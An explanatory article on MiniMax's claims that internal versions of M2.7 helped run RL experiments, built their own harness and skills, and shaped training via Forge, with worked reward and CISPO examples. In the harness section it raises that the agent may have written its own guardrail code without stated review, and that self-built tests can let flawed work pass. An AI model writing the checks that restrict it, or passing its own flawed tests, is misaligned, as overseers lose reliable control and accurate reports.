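# How MiniMax M2.7 took part in its own training

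## What did MiniMax say M2.7 did?

MiniMax M2.7 is a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time. The Chinese company MiniMax announced it on 18 March 2026, calling it "our first model deeply participating in its own evolution" (MiniMax, 2026). The company said it had used unfinished versions of the model to help finish it. By its account, those versions wrote software that they then ran in, kept notes between sessions, and launched and repaired training experiments for MiniMax's researchers. The company also said that in one case the model revised a piece of software on its own for more than 100 rounds.

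MiniMax calls all of this self-evolution, a loose term that covers a model helping to improve the software around it, the process that trains it, or the models that come after it. A model could do one of these without the others, so it matters which of them MiniMax's evidence concerns. Journalists interpreted the term differently. CnTechPost reported in *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) that the model could take part in "its own training", while VentureBeat wrote of its role "in its own creation".

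### The company and the model

Yan Junjie, Yun Yeyi and Zhou Yucong founded MiniMax in Shanghai in December 2021, and the company listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. It makes language models, the video generator Hailuo, and Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters.

M2.7 came five weeks after its predecessor M2.5, which SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI chips and models, dates to 12 February 2026. It keeps the architecture of the first M2 model, which has 229.9 billion parameters according to MiniMax's May technical report, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). About 4% of them, 9.8 billion, are active for any one token (a word or a piece of one). In this design, known as a mixture of experts, each layer holds 256 small sub-networks and a routing step picks eight of them for each token, which makes the model cheap to run for its size. On SWE-bench Pro, a test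 of repairing real software projects, MiniMax measured M2.7 at 56.2%, against 57.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 57.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two of the strongest models of that spring.

MiniMax kept M2.7 proprietary at launch. It published the weights in April 2026 under a licence that restricts commercial use. NVIDIA's *MiniMax M2.7* gives the date as 11 April, while Dataconomy gives it as 12 April. By December 2026 MiniMax had moved on to M4, which has 2.74 trillion parameters, about twelve times as many as M2.7.

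### The terms

Most of the terms below are easiest to follow if you picture an online shop that uses an AI system to handle refunds.

The *weights* are the numbers inside a model that training sets and that determine its output ("parameters" means nearly the same thing). Word suggestions on a phone's keyboard work this way on a small scale. The phone suggests "you" after "thank" because its stored numbers make that word likely. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so a model that has handled a million refunds has the same weights as on its first day unless somebody trains it again.

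In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, developers feed a model massive amounts of diverse data to give it a broad base of information (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For example, a model learns from thousands of recipes that "preheat the" is usually followed by "oven". MiniMax pretrained M2 on 29.2 trillion tokens of web pages, books, academic papers and code. All later training is post-training, which MiniMax credits with "the bulk of M2's real-world capability". MiniMax also says that the development from M2 through M2.5 to M2.7 happened in post-training, which is one reason a model that helps with post-training experiments could matter.

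*Reinforcement learning*, or RL, is part of post-training. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the *reward*. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For the shop, the reward might be one point if the right sum reached the right customer and zero otherwise. For bug fixes, MiniMax bases the reward on software tests. The tests that failed because of the bug must now pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass. MiniMax runs reinforcement learning for the M2 models on a system called Forge.

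A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including the model's reasoning, its requests to use tools and the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a booking assistant whose trajectory ends with "Your flight has been booked". The airline's database may not contain the reservation, so a sensible scorer checks the database.

A model on its own takes in text, puts out text and stops. It cannot open a file or look up an order. The *harness* is the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory, control flow) that turns it into an agent, a system that acts in steps towards a goal. In the shop, the harness passes the customer's message to the model, runs the order lookup that the model asks for, feeds the result back, and ends the loop once the refund has gone through. MiniMax also uses the word "scaffold". Some engineers reserve that word for the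 instructions and tool descriptions, and use "harness" for the loop that runs them. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) also describes the broad usage, in which an agent is a model plus a harness.

MiniMax's accounts repeatedly mention two parts of a harness, skills and persistent memory. A *skill* is a stored set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for one kind of task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder. The shop's refund skill might hold the returns policy and a short script that works out the postage. MiniMax tested M2.7 with 40 skills, each over 2,000 tokens, and reported that the model complied with them 97% of the time. *Persistent memory* is notes that an agent writes to files and reads again in later sessions. If the shop's agent notes on Monday that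 one courier keeps losing parcels, it can read the note on Friday and check the tracking first. The lesson is stored in the file, so the agent loses it if someone deletes the file.

An *evaluation set* is the collection of tasks used to score a model or harness, such as fifty old refund requests whose right answers the shop already knows. A set that small can be useful, and Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. But if the shop keeps rewriting its instructions until they do well on those fifty requests, the final score partly measures how well the instructions fit those particular requests. A fairer test uses a "held-out" set of requests that played no part in choosing the changes.

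### Harness, training process and weights

With these terms it is possible to separate three things that a model could help to change.

The first is its harness. Adding a refund skill, rewriting a prompt or changing when the loop stops immediately changes the behaviour without changing the weights. Sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, are also separate from the weights. Such changes are easy to undo, but they aren't included when someone downloads M2.7. That person gets the weights and has to supply a harness.

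The training process is everything that determines the next set of weights: the data, the practice tasks, the reward, the run's settings and the code that carries it out. Suppose the program that scores refunds has a bug and gives full marks for paying the wrong customer. Fixing the bug changes what the model will learn in the next training run, but doesn't itself change any weights.

Finally, in reinforcement learning, software called the trainer computes new weights from scored trajectories and writes them into the model. A model can influence that step from outside, for example by supplying training data. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) distinguishes SEAL, a system in which a model writes its own training data and its weights undergo a lasting change as a result, from a harness that searches for better answers while the weights stay fixed. *SIA* (2026), a paper on systems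 that improve both the harness and the weights, makes the same distinction and uses "harness" to mean every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* draws the same boundary between model and harness in its notation. It defines the model as a policy, π(a | s; θ), which is the probability that the model produces output a given context s (the text in front of it) and weights θ. The harness and its tools then carry out whatever the output requested and return an observation o, and the next context is s′ = f(s, a, o). A trajectory is the resulting sequence of contexts and outputs, s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Memory, tools and the harness's control flow all belong to the environment, not the policy. Editing the harness therefore changes f but not θ, which changes only through training.

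MiniMax gave three accounts of M2.7 at work, and they fall in different places on this map.

| Account | What M2.7 worked on | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Daily work of the RL team | Training experiments, together with researchers | The training process, and through it the weights of any model that came out of those experiments |
| The loop of more than 100 rounds | The software in which a model writes code | The harness |
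| Machine-learning competitions | Small models for 22 set problems | The weights of those small models, not of M2.7 |

Only the daily work could affect the weights of M2.7 or a successor. It is also closest to what most people would mean by a model taking part in its own training. MiniMax organizes it under what it calls the Model Iteration System, in which researchers set goals and review results, and an internal version of M2.7, the research agent, does much of the work in between. MiniMax's listed steps for the 100-round loop include editing code and running evaluations but not training. M2.7 did train models in the competitions, and it kept notes on each round to guide the next, but the purpose was to test whether it could do machine-learning work unaided.

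### The record and the name

The evidence comes from three documents, all from MiniMax. The launch post of 18 March gives the most detail about the research agent's day-to-day work. It covers self-evolution first, then software engineering, office work and entertainment. The model card, the page that accompanies the downloadable weights, has one paragraph on self-evolution. There, MiniMax repeats the 100 rounds and the competition result but leaves out the post's estimate that M2.7 could handle 30% to 50% of the RL team's workflow. The technical report, published in May, is mostly about the model's architecture, its training data and Forge, with about a page on self-evolution and a short case study on the competitions.

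MiniMax's tone shifted a little between March and May. At launch it wrote that the process "initiates a cycle of model self-evolution", and in the technical report it wrote of "an early step". But the report also claims that an internal M2.7 model generated the research agent's whole workspace with no human-written code, which is a stronger claim than any in the launch post. Other companies' pages add little, and neither SemiAnalysis nor NVIDIA independently confirms MiniMax's account. SemiAnalysis takes its description of the 100 rounds from the model card, and NVIDIA attributes the benchmark results on its page to the launch report.

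The name "M2.7" can also refer to different versions of the model. The downloadable weights are the end product of training, so they cannot have done any of the work that produced them. But training also leaves earlier saved copies, called checkpoints, and an earlier checkpoint can debug the run that produces a later one. "Its own evolution" can therefore only mean that one version of M2.7 helped to make another. MiniMax makes this clear in places. Its launch post credits "an internal version of M2.7" with building the research agent's harness, and the model card uses the same words for the 100-round loop, where the launch post has only "M2.7". For the competitions, the name probably does refer to the released model or something very close to it, since MiniMax lists the result among M2.7's benchmark scores.

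The company has not said in any of these accounts when the internal versions did their work, or how they scored on public tests at the time. M2.7's published results are therefore only a rough guide to how capable the research agent was. The agent may have been noticeably weaker than the released model, particularly early on.

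## What did the research agent do in the daily work of the RL team?

Under the Model Iteration System, a researcher on MiniMax's RL team brought an idea for an experiment, and the research agent helped plan it, ran it, looked for the cause when something went wrong, and reported back. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* gives the system's principle as "humans steer while models build" and says this arrangement developed gradually as the M2 models, which began with routine debugging and reporting, took on more work.

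The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself* describes a diagram of the system published by MiniMax. The upper half shows people configuring and steering a harness, inside which the agent reads documentation, checks code, writes reports and updates its memory. The lower half shows the RL team's workflow in five stages: planning, development, analysis, review, and a loop back to the next experiment. Colours distinguish the phases the agent runs alone from those it shares with people.

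### Who wrote the harness?

The harness serves other teams besides the RL team. MiniMax says in its launch post that its agents work across many departments with very different tools and data, and that it wanted a harness that could handle this variety and work with different research groups. The RL team's routine is the only example the company describes.

The claim that this harness contains no human-written code rests on a single sentence in *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, which calls it a workspace "generated entirely by an internal M2.7 model". MiniMax doesn't say who designed the harness, how much code it contains, how long the work took or how many attempts it needed. Its account of a second, simpler harness, used for machine-learning competitions, suggests how people may have been involved. In March MiniMax wrote that "we designed and implemented" that harness, and in May that it had no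 human-written code. Both can be true if people decided what the software should do and M2.7 wrote it. The research harness may have been made the same way, in which case people contributed a good deal to it without writing any of the code.

M2.7 also must have used an existing harness to write the new one. MiniMax doesn't name it, but ready-made harnesses were available, such as Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programming with a model, in which the company ran several of M2.7's coding tests. The new harness connected to existing systems, such as Forge. "No human-written code" describes only the harness, and most of the systems used to train a model are outside it.

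None of this code is public. The MiniMax model card links to the weights and to guides for running them, but not to the research harness that helped to train the company's models. MiniMax did release the M2.7-era code of OpenRoom, a web demo in which users talk to animated characters, and says that AI wrote most of it.

### The parts of the harness

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists four parts: hierarchical skills, persistent memory, safety guardrails and evaluation infrastructure. The launch post adds connections to data pipelines, training environments and other teams. MiniMax doesn't describe these parts in detail, so some of what follows explains what such parts usually do.

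*Hierarchical skills* let the agent chain actions together. A skill for running an experiment might use smaller skills for launching a job, reading a log and comparing two curves. Arranging skills in layers also saves space, because the agent can load the general skill first and the detailed ones only when it needs them. The 40 skills in MiniMax's tests would together fill at least 80,000 tokens, about 40% of the text M2.7 can take in at once. If the research agent's skills were of similar length, loading all of them would leave much less room for the experiment itself.

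*Persistent memory* helps because an experiment can last for days, and its logs can easily exceed what the model can take in.

*Guardrails* are limits that software enforces on an agent. MiniMax gives no examples, but they might cap the number of chips the agent can reserve or stop it from deleting data without approval. Taken literally, the claim about human-written code also covers the guardrails, which would mean that M2.7 wrote some of the code that restricted it. That would be less worrying if people reviewed the code, or if the agent's account on the computer cluster had its own limits that the harness couldn't change, but MiniMax mentions neither safeguard.

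The *evaluation infrastructure* runs tests and records scores so that the agent can tell whether a change helped. According to MiniMax, the harness also collects feedback and builds evaluation sets for internal tasks by itself, then uses them to revise its own structure, skills, memory mechanisms and connections to outside tools. MiniMax's example of this is the loop of more than 100 rounds. Building tests automatically saves a lot of labour, but if the agent misunderstands what researchers want from a task, it may write a test that contains the same misunderstanding, and its work will pass.

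The *data pipelines* are programs that turn raw material into training tasks. For bug fixing, MiniMax's pipeline starts from changes that programmers made to public projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. It produces a description of the problem, tests that check the solution, and a packaged copy of the project that serves as the *training environment*, where the model attempts the fix and the tests run. The agent is connected to both the pipelines and the environments, so it can prepare an experiment's tasks and find out why one fails to start.

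### One experiment from start to finish

The experiment below and all its numbers are invented. Its steps come from MiniMax's launch post, except the final report, which comes from the diagram.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the model spends too much of its training on easy bugs, and wonders whether it would learn faster without them. If the model fixes a bug in all eight of its attempts, the attempts all score about the same and give training little basis for favouring one over another. The researcher first *discusses* the idea with the agent, which asks what should count as easy. VentureBeat quotes Skyler Miao, MiniMax's head of engineering, as saying that the company intentionally trained M2.7 to be better at planning and "at clarifying requirements with the user".

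For the *literature review*, the agent looks for papers on similar ideas and summarizes them. MiniMax has also used AI for this elsewhere. Olive Song, a senior researcher at the company, told Turing Post about an internal agent that reads every new paper published overnight.

The *specification* is the written plan of the experiment, including what will differ between the runs, what will stay the same and how to compare the results. Here it calls for two runs from the same checkpoint, one using 20,000 bugs and the other leaving out the 6,000 easy ones. The resulting models are then compared on a held-out set of 500 bugs. MiniMax describes the specification as "pre-set" and says that the agent tracks it, which presumably means checking that the experiment follows the plan.

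*Data preparation* comes next. The agent draws up the two lists of bugs, checks that each project still runs, and keeps track of the files the runs need or produce. Then it *launches* the experiment by sending both jobs, each with a file of settings, to a cluster of chips.

While the jobs run, the agent monitors figures such as the average reward. It also profiles the jobs by measuring how long each part takes. On Forge, a single attempt can take anywhere from seconds to hours, so a few slow attempts can leave expensive chips idle.

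At step 412 of the second run, something breaks. The share of attempts that count as correct drops from 58% to 3%.

The agent first *reads the log*, the running record that the programs write, and finds no crash. It then *analyses the metrics* and finds that the attempts are as long as before and use as many tools. A single training step usually changes the weights only slightly, so the model is unlikely to have forgotten how to fix bugs in one step. The few attempts that still count as correct all come from projects written in Go, which points to a fault in the scoring that affects every other programming language.

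To *debug* the scoring, the agent opens some of the failed trajectories and sees that the tests at the end passed. Someone updated the test software during the run, and since step 412 its output has ended with "14 passed, 2 warnings in 3.1s" instead of "14 passed in 3.1s". The scoring program counts passed tests with a parser, which is code that picks information out of text. The parser expects "in" straight after "passed", so when it finds a comma, it reports that no tests passed.

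If left uncorrected, this bug could mistrain the model as well as waste money. MiniMax's reward combines a score for the result with smaller incentives for finishing quickly and for well-formed steps. If the result always scores zero, only the smaller incentives remain, and training keeps rewarding the model for speed and well-formed steps whether or not it has fixed anything.

The *code fix* is one line that allows for warnings. The agent submits it as a *merge request*, a proposal to change the team's shared code, so that colleagues can inspect it first. It also runs a *smoke test*, a very short trial to check that the system works before a long run starts. A good smoke test here would include some bug fixes that don't work and check that they score zero. This matters because a careless repair, such as giving full marks whenever the parser can't read the line, would also make the reward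 curve recover.

The agent restarts both runs from checkpoints saved before the update to keep the comparison fair. It then writes a report that gives the result and describes the fault. MiniMax says this kind of work could previously have required several researchers from different teams. In this example, the idea came from the RL team, but the test software and the scoring code might each belong to someone else.

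### How hard were the real cases?

The invented bug is fairly easy to find because the evidence is visible in the text of the trajectories. Some faults don't show up there. AI Engineer, a site that collects conference talks, mentions a MiniMax investigation into why reinforcement learning had stalled. The cause was numerical precision in the language-model head, the last part of the model, which turns its internal numbers into a probability for each possible token. With a fault like that, the programs can run without an error message and each attempt can look normal. To find the cause, someone has to suspect the arithmetic and run an experiment to test it. MiniMax hasn't said whether the research agent has solved problems this difficult.

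The most detailed debugging example in the launch post is about a live software service, not a training run. When an alert arrives, M2.7 compares the time of the problem with the times of recent software releases, forms a hypothesis and queries the database to check it. It finds that the code lacks a file for creating an index, a lookup table that speeds up searches. It creates the index without blocking other users, then submits a permanent fix. MiniMax says M2.7 has helped cut recovery time to under three minutes "on multiple occasions". RL experiments need similar skills, so the example makes the company's account of the research agent more plausible. But MiniMax presents it as a typical scenario and doesn't say how many incidents took longer or how often M2.7 misidentified the cause.

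For the RL work too, MiniMax has published no log of a real experiment, so nobody outside the company can see which steps the agent handled well and where a researcher had to step in. It has also published no error rates, such as how often the agent's diagnosis was wrong, how often people rejected its code, and how often it missed a fault that someone found later. The last is the most important, because an unnoticed mistake in the scoring can affect everything the model learns from that run. MiniMax estimates that the agent does 30% to 50% of the work, but the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that this is an internal measurement, with too little detail for anyone to reproduce. He treats it as an example of how the company uses its model, which seems a reasonable way to read the whole account.

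### How a lesson reaches the next experiment

MiniMax says that during development it let the model "update its own memory" and build "dozens of complex skills" to help with reinforcement learning experiments. It has released none of the memory or skill files. The closest it comes to describing one is when it mentions the short text file that the agent wrote after each round of the competitions.

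After the invented experiment, a useful note might be only a few lines long:

> Correct attempts dropped suddenly at step 412 because the updated test software prints warnings, which made the parser count zero passed tests. The clue was that tests passed in the trajectories but the reward was zero. The problem was fixed in the scoring code. Removing easy bugs did not cause the drop.

A skill is more general. The agent might turn the same experience into a procedure for any sudden fall in reward: check whether other metrics changed, group the failures by programming language, read ten failed trajectories, and compare the software versions before and after the fall. It could add a short script to group the failures.

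A public skill from outside MiniMax, SkillsMP's *meta-harness*, gives a better idea of what such files look like. It contains instructions for an agent that improves a memory system. The file begins with the skill's name and a description of when to use it, then sets out the agent's job. The agent must analyse results and write new versions, while a separate program runs the benchmarks. The agent must not pass any of its work to other agents, because "constraints get lost when you delegate".

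Suppose two weeks later a different researcher starts a run on another set of tasks, and the reward suddenly falls. The harness finds the old note, or the agent searches for it, and its text becomes part of what the model reads. The agent checks the parser first and finds the fault in minutes. In the notation of the first section, the note has changed the context s but not the weights θ, so the team has gained from the earlier experience without training the model on it.

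The idea is older than M2.7. *Harness Engineering*, a reading list from DAIR.AI, traces it to *Reflexion*, a 2023 paper by Noah Shinn and colleagues, in which an agent turns feedback on a failed attempt into words and reads them before it tries again. In the more recent *Agentic Harness Engineering*, ten rounds of automatic changes to a coding agent's harness raised its first-attempt success rate on Terminal-Bench 2, a test of work at the command line, from 69.7% to 77.0%. The finished harness also raised the scores of models from three other families by 5.1 to 10.1 percentage points. Those models had no part in the original rounds, so their gains came from the harness. The improvement came mainly from tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools), rather than the general instructions in the prompt.

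This kind of transfer would be valuable to a company that replaces its models every few weeks, because a new checkpoint of M2.7 could immediately use the notes and skills of an earlier one. Researchers can also read and correct the files, which they can't do directly with a lesson stored in a model's weights. The weights still matter, because a model has to know when to use a skill and how to follow it. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* describes training examples collected for this purpose.

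Written memory can also preserve mistakes. Imagine that the agent had missed the parsing bug and noted that "dropping easy bugs makes the reward collapse". The claim would fit the reward curve, since the reward fell in the run without the easy bugs. Whenever the agent read the note in a later session, it might advise researchers against a good idea, and they might never run the experiment that could correct the error. A team can reduce this risk by having someone review new notes, or by requiring each note to link to its evidence. MiniMax hasn't said whether it does either, or how the agent removes outdated notes.

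## Did M2.7 change its own weights?

M2.7 did not directly change its own weights. In every account MiniMax has published, M2.7 works on notes, skills, code and settings, while separate software computes the weights. But the research agent helped set up, repair and interpret training experiments, and the results could shape the weights of a later version.

MiniMax has published little about how often this happened with M2.7, but it has described its training method in enough detail to work out where an agent's changes would have an effect.

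### How Forge produces new weights

Before reinforcement learning, MiniMax trains its M2 models with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce selected examples. These examples alternate between reasoning and tool use, so the model learns to act, look at the result and revise its plan.

For reinforcement learning, *The MiniMax-M2 Series* treats the model as a policy and everything outside its text generation as the environment. This lets MiniMax use each pair of a context and the model's output as a separate training sample, whether the harness built that context by adding one message or by rewriting the whole history. The credit each output receives still depends on how the rest of the attempt went.

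Forge, the system that carries this out, has three modules:

- The *agent side* runs harnesses and their tools. It produces trajectories and plays no part in computing weights.
- The *middleware* connects the other two modules. Its Gateway Server carries requests from the harness to the model, and its Data Pool stores the trajectories.
- The *training and inference side* has two engines. The Rollout Engine runs the model and generates its tokens. The Train Engine takes trajectories from the Data Pool, computes new weights and sends them back to the Rollout Engine.

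The next attempts come from a slightly different model, and the cycle repeats. In one sense, every model trained this way takes part in its own training, because it learns from its own attempts. MiniMax means something more by self-evolution, because the research agent works on the system from outside, reading logs and changing code as an engineer would.

Forge could in principle also train on the research agent's own work. *Forge*, a post MiniMax wrote about the system for M2.5, explains that Forge can collect data from any harness that sends its requests through the Gateway, without seeing how the harness works inside. MiniMax doesn't say that it has done this with the research agent's trajectories.

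### How the reward works

At each step of an attempt, MiniMax computes a reward with three terms:

rₜ = α · rₜ(process) + β · rₜ(speed) + rₜ(performance)

The *process* term penalizes mixing languages and badly formed tool requests, and rewards well-structured reasoning. The *speed* term compares the time the attempt took with a reference time, which encourages the model to run tools in parallel. The *performance* term measures success at the task. The coefficients α and β set how much the first two terms count. MiniMax doesn't give their values.

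Suppose that α is 0.1 and β is 0.2, and that a model fixes a bug in three steps. To decide how much credit a step deserves, MiniMax adds up the rewards from that step to the end and subtracts a baseline. The result is the *advantage*. If it is positive, training makes the model's choices at that step more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. With an invented baseline of 0.6, the numbers come out like this:

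| Step | What happens | Reward | Sum from here to the end | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model sends a badly formed tool request (process −1) | 0.1 × −1 = −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | It reconsiders and edits the code | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | It finishes fairly quickly (speed 0.5) and the tests pass (performance 1) | 0.2 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

All three steps get credit for the successful fix, but the first gets a little less because of the faulty request. Without the process term, a long attempt might yield only one score at the end, and it would be hard to tell which of thousands of actions had helped.

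The February post gives a slightly different formula, in which the advantage sums only the speed and performance rewards. The May technical report also includes the process reward. MiniMax may have changed the method after M2.5 or simplified the formula in the post.

### How one token changes the weights

The Train Engine turns these advantages into new weights with a method called CISPO, short for Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization. MiniMax introduced it in *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on an earlier model, and adapted it for the M2 series. Training adjusts the weights θ to increase this quantity:

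J(θ) = E [ (1 / Σᵢ |oᵢ|) · Σᵢ Σₜ sg(r̂ᵢₜ) · Âᵢₜ · log π(oᵢₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ; θ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- q is a task, which MiniMax draws from the training set D together with its answer. The model makes G attempts at each task.
- oᵢ is what the model writes in attempt number i, and |oᵢ| is its length in tokens. oᵢₜ is token number t of that attempt, and oᵢ,<ₜ stands for the tokens before it.
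- π(oᵢₜ | q, oᵢ,<ₜ; θ) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that token, and log is the logarithm.
- Âᵢₜ is the advantage, as in the table above.
- r̂ᵢₜ is a capped ratio. It divides the token's probability under the current weights θ by its probability under θ_old, the weights that produced the attempt. If the ratio exceeds 1 + ε, CISPO uses 1 + ε instead. (MiniMax also uses the letter r for rewards, but this r has a hat.)
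- sg, for "stop-gradient", tells the trainer to treat the ratio as a fixed number. The trainer uses it to scale the update and doesn't try to change the ratio itself.
- The two Σ signs add up the results for all tokens in all G attempts. Dividing by Σᵢ |oᵢ|, the total number of tokens, gives an average per token.
- E is the average over tasks and attempts.

In step 2 of the bug fix, the model writes the token "However" just before it reconsiders its first idea. When it made the attempt, it gave this token a probability of 0.10. The trainer may use the same batch of attempts for several updates, and after the first few the probability has risen to 0.18. The ratio is now 0.18 / 0.10 = 1.8.

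If ε is 0.3, the cap is 1.3. The advantage in step 2 is 0.5, so the multiplier is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. Without the cap, it would be 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. The trainer computes the small change to the weights that would make "However" more likely in this context, multiplies it by 0.65, and averages the result with the changes for all the other tokens.

The cap prevents a few tokens with very high ratios from dominating an update. With the same limit of 1.3, two older methods, PPO and GRPO, would exclude "However" from this update entirely, because its ratio is over the limit and its advantage is positive. *MiniMax-M1* reports that this caused a problem in practice, because words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a model changes its approach. These words are rare, so their ratios quickly went over the limit and they stopped contributing after the first update.

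To test CISPO, MiniMax trained another company's model, Qwen2.5-32B, on mathematics problems. CISPO matched the results of DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO, in half as many training steps. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that capping the ratio makes updates less erratic but introduces a bias. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025), which compares CISPO with a rival method, finds that keeping every token can make training unstable. It also argues that dividing by length, as CISPO does, distorts what the model learns.

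### Where an agent's change would have an effect

An agent could influence this calculation by fixing a bug, changing a setting, altering the mix of training tasks or checking whether the reward measures the right thing. MiniMax's paper on M1 describes an example of each. The examples date from nine months before M2.7's release, and MiniMax doesn't credit any of them to an AI agent, but they show how much such changes can matter.

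The last section mentioned a fault in numerical precision that had stalled reinforcement learning. *MiniMax-M1* describes what appears to be the same fault and how MiniMax fixed it. For each token, the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained on them should have calculated the same probability, but their results differed. This corrupts CISPO's ratio, which should be exactly 1 until the first update. MiniMax checked the model layer by layer, traced the error to the output layer and made that layer calculate with more digits. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose from somewhere above 0.9 to above 0.99, and the reward started to increase.

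A bug in the scoring can reverse the direction of training. In the three-step example, suppose that the parser from the last section wrongly reports that no tests passed. The performance reward in step 3 falls from 1 to 0, and the sum from step 2 onwards falls from 1.1 to 0.1. If the baseline stays at 0.6, the advantage becomes −0.5, and the multiplier for "However" changes from 0.65 to −0.65. The trainer then makes the model less likely to reconsider, even though reconsidering led to the right answer. If an agent repairs the parser by changing one line of code, the multiplier returns to 0.65 and the trainer makes the model more likely to reconsider.

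When MiniMax trained M1, it changed a configuration value in AdamW, the method it used to turn gradients into changes to the weights. A gradient indicates which way to move a weight and how strongly. AdamW divides each gradient by an estimate of its usual size plus a small constant, which is commonly 10⁻⁸ by default. Most of M1's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. For a gradient that is usually about 10⁻¹⁴, the default constant would shrink the change to roughly a millionth of its normal size. MiniMax set the constant to 10⁻¹⁵, which leaves about 90% of the change. The company also lowered another AdamW setting and warned that the defaults could stop training from working at all.

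The order in which Forge uses finished attempts also affects the weights. If the trainer always took whichever attempts finished first, early updates would come mostly from short, easy tasks. Forge therefore limits the trainer to finished attempts within a window at the front of the queue. With 1,000 attempts in the queue and a window of 300, the trainer can't use attempt 301, even if it has finished, until the first attempt has left the queue. A larger window keeps more chips busy but favours easy tasks more.

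When MiniMax trained M1 to produce longer answers, it found that synthetic reasoning problems made the model's output repetitive, so it used fewer of them. For the M2 series, it draws tasks from four areas at once: reasoning, coding, agent work and general questions. Early stages put more weight on reasoning and general questions, and later stages add more coding and agent work. MiniMax also makes the tasks longer and harder as training goes on. An agent that analyses an experiment and recommends more coding tasks would change the set D, and therefore the behaviour that training reinforces.

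For some tasks, M1's reward came from another model that judged the answers. MiniMax found that this judge gave longer answers higher scores even when they were no better. Tests before training often failed to prevent the problem, so the company monitored answer lengths during the run and recalibrated the judge when answers grew longer without improving. A research agent would be well suited to this monitoring, which involves watching several curves for days and noticing when two of them diverge.

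MiniMax doesn't name any training setting that M2.7 changed. In its launch post, MiniMax credits the agent with code fixes and with "identifying and configuring subtle yet key changes", but doesn't describe any of them. The technical report also mentions adjusted configurations without giving an example. The only settings it names in connection with M2.7, such as temperature, come from the loop of more than 100 rounds, and they control how a finished model picks tokens.

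There is therefore no way to estimate how much the agent's work affected the weights. A code fix could be anything from a repair like the one for M1's output layer, which can determine whether training works at all, to a correction to the format of a log file, which would change nothing in the model.

### From one research agent to the next

The process is self-reinforcing only if an agent's work leads to a better model and that model then becomes the agent. This takes four steps, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

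| Link | What MiniMax documents | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| An experiment's result leads to a new skill or setting | The agent updates its memory, builds skills, and edits code and settings | Which results led to which changes |
| The new skill or setting affects the next training run | The agent launches experiments, and its harness supports the work that produces new models | That a change by the agent went into the run that produced a released model |
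| The run produces a new checkpoint | The Train Engine computes new weights from scored trajectories | Nothing, since this is how Forge normally works |
| The new checkpoint becomes the research agent | The M2 models took on more of this work as they became more capable | That a checkpoint from a run the agent had helped with replaced it, and did the job better |

The most important gap is in the second link. Teams usually test an idea in a small experiment and throw away the resulting weights, though they may use the idea in the main training run if it works. The launch post mostly describes experiments, while *The MiniMax-M2 Series* is less consistent. Its introduction describes M2.7 investigating failed training runs on MiniMax's systems, but its conclusion describes M2.7 debugging "its own training runs". The first description could refer to experiments on any model, while the second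 suggests that an earlier checkpoint of M2.7 worked on the runs that produced the released model. MiniMax doesn't give enough detail to tell which it means.

Still, it seems reasonable to infer that some of the agent's work reached a released model. The launch post says that the research harness drives the cycle that produces the next generation of models, "under the guidance set by researchers". It would be strange for a company to give an agent a large share of its experimental work and then use none of the results.

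The last link is also plausible, because a team with a better checkpoint has good reason to use it. But a new checkpoint could be better at fixing bugs without being better at choosing or interpreting experiments. To show that the path forms a loop in which each agent improves on the last, MiniMax would need to compare successive checkpoints on the same research tasks with the same harness.

An agent's work can also reach the weights through *prompt distillation*, MiniMax's method for training written instructions into a model. For instance, experts had noticed that early models overused template-like gradient backgrounds when building web pages, so they wrote instructions to discourage this. MiniMax collected examples from a model that could read the full instructions, then removed some of the instructions during training so that the model learned to follow them without seeing them.

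The same method could permanently build the research agent's skills into a new model. For example, an agent might first read a skill for investigating a sudden fall in reward, and a later model might debug that way without having to read it. MiniMax doesn't say whether any of the skills in its training examples came from the research agent.

### Where the training data came from

M2.7's weights also depend on much work by people and other models. Besides the GitHub projects described earlier, MiniMax used questions and answers from the programming site Stack Overflow to create command-line tasks. For building applications, its engineers wrote task templates, instructions for the model and criteria for judging the results. For role-play, MiniMax generated conversations between several models and used feedback from users of its products.

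AI agents did much of the preparation. To create a command-line task, for example, an agent wrote the test and set up the software environment, then repaired them until the test passed or the agent ran out of attempts. MiniMax doesn't say which model did this. If it was an earlier M2 model, the series helped to train itself by writing exercises for later models, in addition to the work that MiniMax calls self-evolution.

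The technical report says that many of the training examples for office work and web research came from "a rotating set of strong teacher models". Training one model on the output of another is called *distillation*, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. MiniMax doesn't name the teachers, so they could be its own models, other companies' models or both.

Anthropic has accused MiniMax of using its model Claude without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, which Anthropic published on 23 February 2026, attributes more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax. Anthropic said these exchanges came through fraudulent accounts and focused on coding by agents and tool use. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half of this traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release.

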